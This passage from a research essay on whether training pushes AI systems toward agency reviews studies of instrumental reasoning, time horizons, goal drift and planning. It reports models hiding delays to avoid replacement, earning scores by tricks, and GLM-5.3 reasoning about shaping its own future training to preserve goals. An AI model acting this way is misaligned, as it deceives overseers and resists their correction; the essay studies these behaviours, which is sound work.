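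The gain carries over less well to longer tasks when the training tasks are short. In *R-Horizon* (2025), reinforcement learning on math problems improved a model's results by 36.6 percent on single competition problems but by only 9.1 percent on tasks that combined two of them. If training had taught the model to plan further ahead in general, it should have helped more with the combined tasks. But both studies measured success, so we can't tell from either whether the models planned further ahead or made fewer mistakes.

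In their 2025 paper *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, Yufei He and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals, such as staying in operation or gaining resources. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, contains 76 prompts in six groups. In one prompt, the model manages a three-person team and has to report to a boss on a day when illness has delayed the work. The boss cares only about results and may replace the model, which gives it a reason to hide the delay.

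Separately developed models are hard to compare on such prompts because they differ in size, data and design as well as in training. Alparslan and colleagues avoided this problem by using the OLMo checkpoints described earlier, where the share of answers with instrumental reasoning rose from 25 to 46 percent and then fell. But much of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. After the first checkpoint, the model went through preference tuning, in which it learned from pairs of answers where people or other models had preferred one to the other. By the end of that stage, before reinforcement learning, the share was already 38 percent.

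It then stayed between 34 and 41 percent for most of the first 450 steps of reinforcement learning. The 46 percent at step 200 may be partly noise, since the checkpoints before and after it were at 34 and 38 percent. Compared with the model that entered reinforcement learning, the main change is a fall from 29 prompts to 9. The share also fell in the larger version of the model between its first and last checkpoints, with 17 prompts that stopped producing such reasoning and 7 that began (sign test, *p* ≈ 0.06). Without checkpoints in between, nobody can tell how much of that change came from reinforcement learning.

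The fall is what the "permit" reading predicts, since a reward for correct math and code pays nothing for avoiding shutdown. Several things besides reward could have contributed, though:

- Some prompts use harmful-sounding language, and a model could learn to react to the wording. Alparslan and colleagues checked for this and found that the wording explained about 15 percent of the variation in scores. Removing its simplest effects left the trend unchanged.
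- Every answer stopped at 1,024 tokens. If later checkpoints reasoned at greater length, the judge may have seen less of their final answers.
- No copy of the model received shuffled rewards, so some of the change could come from continued training of any kind.

### New behavior or more of the old

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model tries, so it may create planning or only bring out planning the model had already learned from predicting text. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories of language models, reports evidence for both. Several studies found that reinforcement learning mostly brings out methods the model already had, and one found that it settles on a single style of answer from the earlier training text. Another found that long training with periodic resets led models to strategies absent from the starting model.

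The difference is partly one of degree. Suppose a model plans in one run out of a thousand, and each update raises the odds of planning by 5 percent. After 200 updates, the odds are about 17,000 times higher, and the model plans in roughly 95 percent of runs. A researcher who sampled the starting model 500 times would have a 61 percent chance of never seeing it plan, and might conclude that training created the ability.

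Training can make a system much more agentic, though, just by amplifying behavior it already had. Whether training drives agency therefore depends less on whether the behavior is new than on whether it spreads to situations where training doesn't reward it. If training on short tasks also amplified long-range planning, it would be driving the system toward agency, even if every element of the planning came from human text.

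### The missing experiment

No study described here varies only the reward horizon over many steps, keeping the language model, data and amount of computation the same, and then measures planning in general. *MONA* made a similar comparison, but only for two steps and a few undesirable strategies. A fuller version is possible with existing methods.

Researchers would start from one open model and a set of tasks that last 64 actions, with a score for each action. An action here is a complete command, together with any reasoning the model writes before it. They would train copies that differ only in how many scores count toward each action:

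*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *r*ₜ₊₁ + … + *r*ₜ₊ₕ₋₁

Here *r*ₜ is the score at step *t*, and *h* is the reward horizon, set to 1, 4, 16 or 64. Near the end of a task, the sum stops at the last action. Sums over longer horizons are larger and vary more, so researchers would rescale them to keep the updates comparable. Every copy would run each task to the end, even when *h* is 1, so that all copies used the same amount of computation. For each horizon, a control copy would receive the same sums shuffled among its attempts.

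The planning test would use new tasks with forks like the one above, where the model can take a small gain now or a larger one *d* actions later. The largest *d* at which it reliably waits is an estimate of its planning horizon. Researchers would also ask the model which path leads to the larger gain, to tell whether a model that doesn't wait is unwilling to or couldn't work out the answer. They would block the longer path halfway on some forks, because a model following a habit will continue as before, while one that is planning will look for a way around.

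The starting model should already plan well ahead, for example by waiting for gains about 8 actions away. Training copies of it with horizons of 1 and 4 could then shorten their planning as well as lengthen it.

| Comparison | If training drives agency | If training only permits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Reward horizon of 1 or 4 | Planning horizon rises above 8 | It stays near 8 or falls |
| Reward horizon of 16 | Planning horizon passes 16 and keeps rising | It rises toward 16 and levels off, perhaps with a small overshoot |
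| Reward horizon of 64 | Planning horizon rises | Planning horizon rises |
| Shuffled rewards | It may rise too, if the cause lies in how networks learn | Little change |
| Tasks that stored responses can solve | Planning spreads anyway | Planning stays the same or gives way to stored responses |

Both readings predict that planning will increase at the longest horizon, so the test that separates them is at the shortest horizons. If planning increased there with real rewards but not with shuffled ones, that would mean training favors planning ahead even when it rewards only short-term success. A similar increase with both kinds of reward would point to the training method itself, such as the clipping that makes a model repeat its most likely answers, or to a drive of McShea's fourth kind.

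One run per horizon would not be enough, because the OLMo results depended so much on the checkpoint. With ten independent runs, nine rises and one fall would give a *p* of about 0.02. The researchers would also have to fix their settings and stopping points in advance. Keeping whichever runs scored best over all 64 actions would itself select for foresight. The copies with a horizon of 1 could then end up farsighted for the same reason that the populations of short-sighted learners began to cooperate.

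## Trends across generations of language models

Comparing released language models shows what changed from one generation to the next but not why, because developers change the data, size and training all at once and don't train a control copy with shuffled rewards. Researchers can still run many of the old models on new tests, though. The longest series of comparable results comes from METR's time horizons.

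### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which rates a model by the length of the tasks it can finish. METR timed skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and had each model attempt the same tasks. It then fitted a curve relating each model's chance of success to the time people took. The model's time horizon is the human completion time at which its curve crosses 50 percent.

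The typical long task in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* resembles debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault. According to METR, a thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because many workers could share them out.

From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon among language models doubled about every seven months. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of 228 tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 5 hours and 20 minutes, compared with about 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4. On this set, the horizon doubled every 131 days for models since 2023 and every 89 days for those since 2024.

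The figures for 2026 are higher and much less certain. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 with a horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its list and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

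The growth rate of time horizons is more trustworthy than any single horizon. METR's January set included 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But if the human times were all off in the same direction by as much as people differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3.

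### The highest horizons and the lowest

METR's time-horizon curve follows the record-holding models, so it tracks the maximum. McShea expects the maximum to rise whether a trend is driven or passive, so even a steep rise is weak evidence on whether training drives agency or only permits it.

Passive spread alone can produce a steady rise in the highest horizon if the number of models grows fast enough. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals rises in equal steps on a logarithmic scale, whereas the spread of a fixed number of fair-coin walks grows only with the square root of time. The steady rise would therefore suggest an upward bias if the number of models were fixed, but that number has not been fixed. Suppose each lineage moves up or down one unit per step on a fair coin flip, and the number of lineages doubles every ten steps. In the long run, the highest lineage rises by about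 37 units every hundred steps and doesn't slow down, although no lineage has any upward bias.

For the test of the minimum, researchers would need the time horizons of the least agentic models in each year, which METR doesn't collect. Its January update covered only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out some because they were no longer available, and others because they were too far behind the best models of their time to be likely to affect the trend. It also left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because they would have needed significantly different scaffolding. These choices make sense for tracking the frontier, but they exclude weaker models that a test of the minimum would have to include.

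The average has the same problem because METR's list covers only leading models. Image labelers and spam filters can't attempt the tasks, and many are still in use. So there are probably still systems with minimal agency, but as with bacteria, we can't infer much from their persistence about whether training pushes other systems toward more agency.

### Pairs within one family

METR's original tasks allow six comparisons between successive models from one family.

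| Earlier model | Later model | Time horizon in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 (November 2023) | 5.4 → 8.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 56 → 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75 → 122 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 86 → 114 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 114 → 289 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 138 → 173 |

The newer tasks add a seventh pair, Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and all seven pairs show a rise. If rises and falls were equally likely, all seven would move in the same direction about once in 64 tries (*p* ≈ 0.02).

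That result is weaker than it looks, because the seven pairs come from only four families and two developers. If pairs within a family tend to change in the same direction, each family should count once, which gives four rises out of four and a *p* of about 0.13. A shared name also doesn't prove that one model was built from another, since a developer may train a new model from scratch and give it the next number.

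Some of the increases from one model to the next are no larger than the measurement error. When METR ran the same models on the same tasks with two sets of evaluation software, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. These shifts of about a third are as large as the gaps between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 or between GPT-5 and its successor. The gap between the two versions of GPT-4 almost disappeared on the newer tasks, where their horizons were 3.5 and 3.6 minutes.

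The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems, so raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This unevenness affects comparisons between the speed of early and late progress, but not a sign test, which ignores the size of the steps.

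Selection by developers is a more serious difficulty, because a company has little reason to release a successor that does worse. In the earlier example of a developer who trains three versions and releases the best, a released model beats its predecessor seven times in eight even though training has no bias. The chance of seven rises in a row would then be 39 percent. The absence of falls among released models is roughly what we would expect even if falls were common among the versions developers threw away.

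### What a longer horizon says about agency

Time horizons, even if measured perfectly, would show only ability. METR gives each model an explicit task, picks scaffolding that suits the model, and adjusts the set-up to remove failures that don't reflect what the model can do. This is the right way to find out how much a model can accomplish, but it hides differences in inclination, such as a tendency to give up early. The measures of goal-directedness described earlier try to isolate those differences.

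The time horizon measures how long a task takes people, not how many steps the model needs. METR notes that agents usually finish a task several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go where a person would work in stages. A task that takes a programmer two hours may therefore require little planning from the model.

METR's results for GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes, suggest that success often depends on whether a model has a particular skill. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its only problem were a constant risk of losing track of the task, its success rates on these tasks should have been similar, somewhere near half.

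Long tasks reward recovery from setbacks, but according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers judged at least 16 percent of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. A model that earns its score by a trick has shown less skill at the task than the score implies, but it may have pursued the score itself very effectively.

### *The Hot Mess of AI*

If training drove models toward agency, more capable models should pursue some outcome more consistently. Their failures should be more consistent too, because a model that pursues the wrong goal will tend to fail in the same direction. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested whether models fail in this way or erratically. The title comes from co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 theory that more intelligent entities behave less coherently.

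They gave a fixed model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is how much the results scatter around that average. The share of the error that comes from variance is the "error-incoherence":

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

with both sums taken over all the questions. A value of 0 means that the model fails in exactly the same way each time, and a value of 1 means that its errors have no consistent direction.

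Suppose a model must write a program that passes one test, and it succeeds in 40 percent of attempts. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average result is 0.4, which is 0.6 below a perfect score. The squared bias is therefore 0.6², or 0.36, and the variance is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. The total error is the sum of the two, 0.6. The error-incoherence is the variance's share of that total, 0.24 / 0.6 = 0.4.

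Hägele and colleagues applied this split to Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family at sizes up to 32 billion weights. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), fixed real software bugs (SWE-bench), and answered questions about AI risk, such as whether they would object to being disconnected. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used an equivalent split based on the probability the model gave each answer.

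Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions, in every setting and model family. Models tend to reason longer on hard questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. They split each question's attempts at the median length and found that the longer half was much more incoherent, although both halves were about equally accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were less consistent or about the same, though this trend was noisy. As models grew, bias fell at a similar rate for easy and hard questions alike, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions, so it made up a growing share of their error on those questions.

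The effect of size was clearer in an artificial task. The researchers trained networks to imitate a program that moves down a bowl-shaped surface in steps of equal length, then let each network continue from its own predictions. Larger networks got closer to the bottom. But as size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned where to go sooner than they learned to go there consistently.

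Hägele and colleagues also report a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organizations by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent. The survey probably deserves little weight here because it measures how people judge coherence.

### How much the incoherence counts against a drive

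A drive toward coherent goals should be most visible in long and difficult tasks. Soares argues that a system that does well on them must keep returning to the same target after each obstacle. If larger models' errors on such tasks are less consistent, then size alone doesn't make their failures look like the pursuit of a stable wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents.

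But scattered failures don't imply a lack of goals. A chess player who always wants to win may lose differently each game because opponents expose different weaknesses. Consistent failures don't imply a goal either. An image labeler that calls every wolf a dog has an error-incoherence of 0, though it has no goals. Error-incoherence is relevant to whether models consistently pursue a *wrong* goal, but it can't distinguish a model that pursues the right goal clumsily from one that pursues no goal.

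Error-incoherence is also partly a measure of success. With a pass rate of *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*) and the error is 1 − *p*, so their ratio is always *p*. This is why the error-incoherence of 0.4 in the single-test example equals the pass rate of 40 percent. A model that improves from 40 to 80 percent on one test becomes twice as "incoherent". This effect can't easily explain why incoherence rose on long and difficult tasks, where pass rates are usually lower, but it makes comparisons between small and large models hard to interpret.

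Variance can also make up a larger share of a model's error while falling in absolute terms. If a small model's error of 0.50 is half variance, and a large model's error of 0.10 is 70 percent variance, the variance has fallen from 0.25 to 0.07 even though its share has risen, so the large model is more consistent in the ordinary sense.

Longer attempts may also be less coherent because models write more once they have made a mistake. When Hägele and colleagues told models to reason for longer, incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4, whereas it was higher in attempts that happened to run long. They suggest that a larger budget leaves room to backtrack and correct mistakes. Averaging several answers to the same question also reduced the variance, in inverse proportion to the number of answers. This variance looks more like noise that better error correction could remove than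 a permanent feature of capable models.

Hägele and colleagues argue that coherence should be difficult because systems that optimize a fixed objective make up a vanishingly small part of all possible dynamical systems. This counting argument has the same flaw as Kapelko's, since the rarity of such systems doesn't show that training will fail to find them.

The study's most important caveat for safety is that all its tasks had a clear right answer that matched what the developers wanted. Where a developer rewards the wrong thing, the study predicts that consistent error will dominate as models improve, because a more capable model will pursue the faulty reward more exactly. The study is therefore decent evidence against the idea that scale by itself makes models coherent, but only weak evidence against a drive toward agency. It also compared model sizes within one family and tested its three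 leading models side by side, not as successive generations.

### Keeping a goal under pressure

A more direct way to test coherence is to give a model a goal and see whether the model keeps it. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues had models manage a simulated stock portfolio. They instructed some models to maximize profits and others to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the models received news stories and emails from unhappy staff and investors that favored the other goal, though none contained an instruction to switch to it.

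A model's drift score is the share of its budget that it invests according to its goal when left alone, minus the share that it invests that way under pressure. A model that puts 80 percent into stocks that fit its goal when left alone and 60 percent under pressure scores 0.2. Because the score compares a model only with itself, a lack of trading skill mostly cancels out, so drift is closer to a measure of inclination than a time horizon is.

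All four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) drifted from their goals to some degree. With a plain instruction to maximize profits, their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, so each redirected more than half of its budget. A second version of the test included blunter instructions that called profit the "one and only goal". The best agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra scaffolding, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

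In another version, the models first had to pursue a temporary goal, such as raising money, and then return to their original one. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more they drifted. Sometimes they failed to sell the stocks they had bought for the temporary goal, despite instructions to do so. Arike and colleagues found that drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns from earlier in the text. This is a simpler explanation than the one Kokotajlo's prediction would suggest, that a means could be starting to become an end. A model that has bought oil stocks eight times in a row may buy them a ninth time because it is repeating the pattern.

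The four models differed a great deal, and the differences were related to capability, but models from a single period can't show a trend across generations. Running the same simulation on their successors would be a good test, because it needs little skill and scores have plenty of room to fall as well as rise.

Research on models' preferences gives clearer evidence of a trend toward coherence. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no consistent ranking, and choosing at random would produce such a cycle a quarter of the time. Larger and more capable models had fewer cycles, and scoring outcomes on a single numerical scale predicted their choices better.

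This result is compatible with the incoherence that Hägele and colleagues found. A model states each preference in one short answer, while an agent has to keep to its aim through hundreds of steps in which errors accumulate. Capability can also explain part of the result, since a model that understands the outcomes better will describe them more consistently. A model could also rank outcomes consistently, based on the values in its training text, without acting to bring any of them about. The result is still modest evidence for the "drive" reading, because it makes one ingredient of goal-directedness more common in larger models, and the training of these models didn't obviously reward consistent answers to such questions.

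### A report from late 2026

The "drive" reading predicts that models plan beyond the reward horizon. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, October 2026) bears on this prediction. While reviewing routine tests of the language model GLM-5.3, Højmark and Newman noticed that it occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape future models. Both work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior.

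In some cases, GLM-5.3 reasoned that a harmful action taken now might be reinforced and become more likely later. In others, it considered what kind of agent it wanted to be. Nobody had asked it to reason this way, and the tests didn't mention training. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers shared, but Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

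Reasoning of this kind concerns consequences after the episode ends, which cannot affect the reward in that episode. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that it grew out of reasoning about how to earn reward, which reinforcement learning does favor. OpenAI has also observed elaborate reasoning about training and evaluation in one of its models by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. If Højmark and Newman are right, a habit that earned reward within the episode spread to questions beyond it, which would somewhat support the "drive" reading. Alternatively, the model may have picked up the idea from the large amount of human writing about how AI systems are trained.

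Written reasoning also does not show that distant consequences decided what a model did. Near and distant motives can lead to the same action, as in Mallen and Shlegeris's example, so researchers would have to find situations where they lead to different actions.

### Why single cases don't make a trend

Reports of cases like this one can become more common even if the behavior does not, because researchers are looking harder every year. Suppose a certain kind of reasoning occurs in one transcript out of 100,000, in both old and new models. A team that read 10,000 transcripts from an old model would have about a 10 percent chance of finding an example. A team that used software to search a million transcripts from a new model would expect to find ten.

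Newer models also write out much more of their reasoning, so researchers have more text in which to find a striking passage. An older model that considered the same things without writing them down would leave no trace of having done so. Researchers also rarely publish reports about models that did nothing unusual, so cases where a newer model showed less agency than its predecessor, or the same amount, are mostly missing from the record.

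A single case can still refute a claim that something never happens, and GLM-5.3 shows that a model can consider effects beyond the episode without being prompted to. To show that models do this more than they used to, researchers would have to run the same tests on older and newer models from the same families, search all the transcripts in the same way, and report how often the reasoning occurred in each model. Højmark and Newman recommend also tracking the reasoning throughout training, not only in the finished model. If researchers counted how often it occurred at each checkpoint and how often it changed what the model did, they could compare each checkpoint with the one it was trained from instead of relying on an anecdote about one model.

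## What developers and buyers select for

The average agency of AI models can rise even if training doesn't tend to make individual models more agentic. Suppose a company sells a translation model and a coding agent, and customers prefer the agent. The company builds three new versions of the agent and stops selling the translation model. Its average model is now more agentic, even if each new version is no more agentic than the original agent.

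### Sorting among lineages

Biologists call the equivalent process species sorting. Species of different sizes, for example, may split or die out at different rates, as probably happened among the hoofed mammals described earlier.

Jablonski describes a way to separate sorting from other processes, which builds on an equation by the geneticist George Price. Applied to AI models, the equation is

change in average agency = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* Δ*z*) / *w̄*

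Here *z* is a model's agency, *w* is the number of successors it leaves, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. Δ*z* is how much more agentic those successors are than the model. The first term is the effect of sorting, and the second is the effect of changes between a model and its successors.

Suppose five models score 2 for agency and five score 6, so the average is 4. Each low-scoring model has one successor, and each high-scoring model has three. If every successor matches its parent, the new average is (5 × 2 + 15 × 6) / 20 = 5, and sorting accounts for the whole increase. If every successor instead scores 0.5 lower than its parent, the average still rises, to 4.5. Agency fell in all 20 parent-child pairs, so a sign test on the pairs would correctly detect the decline within lineages but wrongly suggest that the population's average fell too.

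A trait can also spread because it accompanies another trait that is selected for, which Jablonski calls hitchhiking. Buyers may choose a model because it is accurate or cheap. If the most accurate models are also the most agentic, agency will spread even though nobody asked for it.

Chance plays a part too. Jablonski notes that most groups contain few species at any one time, so random extinctions can change a group's average more easily than random deaths can change the average of a large population. Only a few companies train the leading AI models, so one bankruptcy or lawsuit could make the average model more or less agentic.

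### Why agents might displace tools

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew an influential distinction between tools and agents. A tool calculates which action would best achieve some result and displays the answer, while an agent also carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it scores possible routes but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work in much the same way.

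In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that tools will lose to agents, first because human checks slow tools down. If a human check takes a share *h* of the time for each decision, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. A trading firm whose human overseers account for half the delay can at most double its speed by improving its program, and the faster the program gets, the more the firm gains by removing the overseers.

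Gwern's best example is chess played by teams of humans and computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From around 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square. Customers also want results more than advice, as when a driver who asks for directions would usually prefer to be driven there.

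The second half of the argument is that agents learn better. Suppose a model has to find the temperature at which a material fails, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. It needs on the order of a thousand tests to find the answer to within a degree if it picks temperatures at random, but only ten if it chooses each test to halve the remaining range. Some skills are almost impossible to learn from data collected at random. A robot arm that moves at random will hardly ever grip anything, so a record of its movements contains almost no successes to learn from.

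Gwern's essay also gives what it calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only answer questions. This is true of the best possible systems, but it doesn't show which system training will find or what that system will cost. As Gwern acknowledges, the proof also assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

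A larger problem is that many of the things Gwern counts as actions have little to do with agency, in the sense of pursuing outcomes and planning ahead. One is attention, which lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input. An image labeler with attention is more accurate, but it still only outputs a label.

### Bounded services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, gives the main opposing view. People value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and Drexler argues that a collection of services could do all of it. One of those services would be developing new ones, so the collection could become as general as any single agent. Developers would have little reason to take the greater risk of building one system that improves itself and pursues broad goals.

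Drexler and Gwern both cite experiments in which Barret Zoph and Quoc Le used reinforcement learning to design neural networks. Gwern cites them to show that agency helps even with classifying images, and Drexler to show that reinforcement learning can produce something that isn't an agent. Drexler's point matters more to whether models in use are agents, because the finished classifier doesn't acquire the agency of the process that designed it.

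Drexler also expects optimization pressure to keep services narrow. A component that spends computation on anything besides its task is less efficient, so developers will tend to replace it. This is a reason to expect less agency in a translation model as developers improve it, but not in a system whose task is to run a long project.

Drexler partly agrees with Gwern about competition. He expects firms and armies to let AI systems make decisions where speed is critical, as in financial trading and missile defense. But long-term strategy leaves time to think. American nuclear strategy, for example, took shape over decades of planning, even though it provides for a response within minutes. A system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options, so a leader can choose among them quickly and keep control.

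Drexler's services include "stable, task-focused agents", which narrows the disagreement. A coding agent that works for a week and then stops would fit the services model and would be far more agentic than an image labeler, so the average agency of AI systems could rise a great deal in the world Drexler describes. But he doubts that people need systems whose goals persist after their tasks end.

In *The Platform*, Drexler extends this point to very long plans. A model could write a decades-long plan as a single bounded task, and people would compare it with other plans and discard most of them. The model would have a very long planning horizon but would not be trying to bring about any of its plans.

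### What companies are building

Gwern's argument about use has held up well. In a paper listed on LawZero's research page, Bengio and colleagues write that the leading companies are increasingly focused on general agents that plan and act on their own. Developers now train models directly on long tasks, as in the command-line training described earlier, instead of only adding scaffolding to a chatbot.

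Consumer products have also moved toward agency. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026 and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month in December, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases without an instruction each time. Meta sells a rival, Muse. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half. That figure comes from the seller and counts sign-ups rather than people who let the agent act for them, but it still suggests that buyers want more than advice.

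OpenAI also wants agents to do its own research. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it set the goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Drexler expected AI to automate AI research too, but he thought a range of specialized tools would do it without a general agent.

Drexler and Gwern both have a mixed record on learning. Drexler pictured specialized systems for different tasks, but one language model can now translate, write software and answer medical questions. Gwern considered passive learning inferior, but language models learned most of what they know that way, by predicting text that people wrote. Reinforcement learning then made them much better at taking actions.

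Drexler sees recent products as support for the services model. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* notes that systems with many components have become dominant, and describes "agentic" workflows as a way to organize task-focused behavior. That description fits a coding agent that repairs one fault and stops. It fits less well with a personal agent that stays connected to someone's accounts and acts on its own initiative, though sending email and buying things are still far from the strategic decisions that Drexler expects people to keep for themselves.

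### Systems that stay near the floor

Many AI systems are useful without acting. A spam filter returns one of two labels. An embedding model turns a passage into a list of numbers that a search program can use to find passages with similar meanings. Small language models fill in forms or summarize messages on a phone. These systems are fast and cheap, and agents create some of the demand for them. For example, a coding agent may use an embedding model to search a large collection of files.

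An AI forecaster can be highly capable even if it returns only a probability. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. The best are usually specialized systems from startups, which fits Drexler's expectations, but Alexander puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind. A forecaster that can search for evidence and decide what to look up next may also be more agentic than its output suggests.

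The survival of such systems shows that buyers don't want agency everywhere, but like the survival of bacteria, it is weak evidence for or against a drive. The average level of agency also depends on what is averaged. Suppose a company uses nine classifiers that plan nothing and one coding agent that plans 50 steps ahead. The average planning horizon across its systems is 5 steps. If the classifiers handle 999 of every 1,000 requests, the average across requests is 0.05. If the agent accounts for 90 percent of spending, the average across dollars is 45. If the company doubled its use of agents, the average could rise by one measure and fall by another.

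A task can outlast the simple system that performed it. If a company replaces its spam filter with a general language model instructed to label each message, the output stays the same. But unlike the old filter, the new system could plan and act if someone gave it tools. Researchers who counted only tasks would miss this change.

### LawZero's attempt to build without goals

LawZero blames both imitation learning and reinforcement learning for giving AI systems unwanted goals, and it is trying to build a highly capable system that has none. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the ways a system can affect the world). They want to increase intelligence and limit the other two. Limiting affordances is a matter of product design, so the attempt is informative mainly as a test of whether training can produce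 great intelligence without goals.

The core of the design is the Predictor, the model that estimates whether statements are true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains how its training would differ from that of a language model. Developers would sort the training data into facts and communication acts. A measured temperature in Zagreb would count as a fact, while a claim that the world will warm by 1.5 degrees by 2035 would be recorded only as something a certain person said. The Predictor would then have to explain why people say things, instead of learning to say them itself.

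The other safeguard is consequence invariance, meaning that the training signal never depends on what happens as a result of an answer. LawZero illustrates the risk with a footballer at the World Cup who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. A predictor with any influence on events could learn to do the same if training rewarded it. The Predictor's score would come only from a fixed set of data, which its answers can't change.

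Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software would query the Predictor for the probability of harm if the answer is released and if it isn't. Suppose a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor might estimate a 55 percent chance that they would, and a 30 percent chance that saying so would lead to harm. The software would then withhold the answer.

So far, LawZero has produced a theory and a plan. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical argument that such training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause serious harm, a Predictor would have to coordinate false answers to many separate questions, and nothing in the training would reward that coordination. The argument also assumes that such coordinated patterns are rare before training starts. This assumption resembles the counting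 arguments discussed earlier and needs the same kind of check against real networks. LawZero has proposed experiments to test its assumptions. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article from November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, initially to monitor other companies' AI systems.

A Predictor that matched leading models on hard scientific questions, and showed no sign of pursuing anything, would show that a system can be highly capable with almost no goal-directedness. It would not show that ordinary training is neutral, because LawZero would have deliberately removed the usual rewards for agency. If the Predictor instead began to slant its answers to influence events, although no training signal had rewarded that, it would be some of the strongest evidence yet that training drives systems toward agency. If it learned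 less than leading models, that would support Gwern's claim that tools learn worse than agents.

Developers could also reintroduce agency through selection. If LawZero trained ten Predictors and released the one customers found most useful, that choice would depend on consequences even though no training signal depended on them.

Buyers may not want a Predictor on its own. A simple program could ask it which of several actions is most likely to succeed, carry out that action, and repeat. The combination would be an agent even if the Predictor alone is not. LawZero itself is researching agentic extensions that keep the agency in separate code people can inspect.

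### Telling design from a push in training

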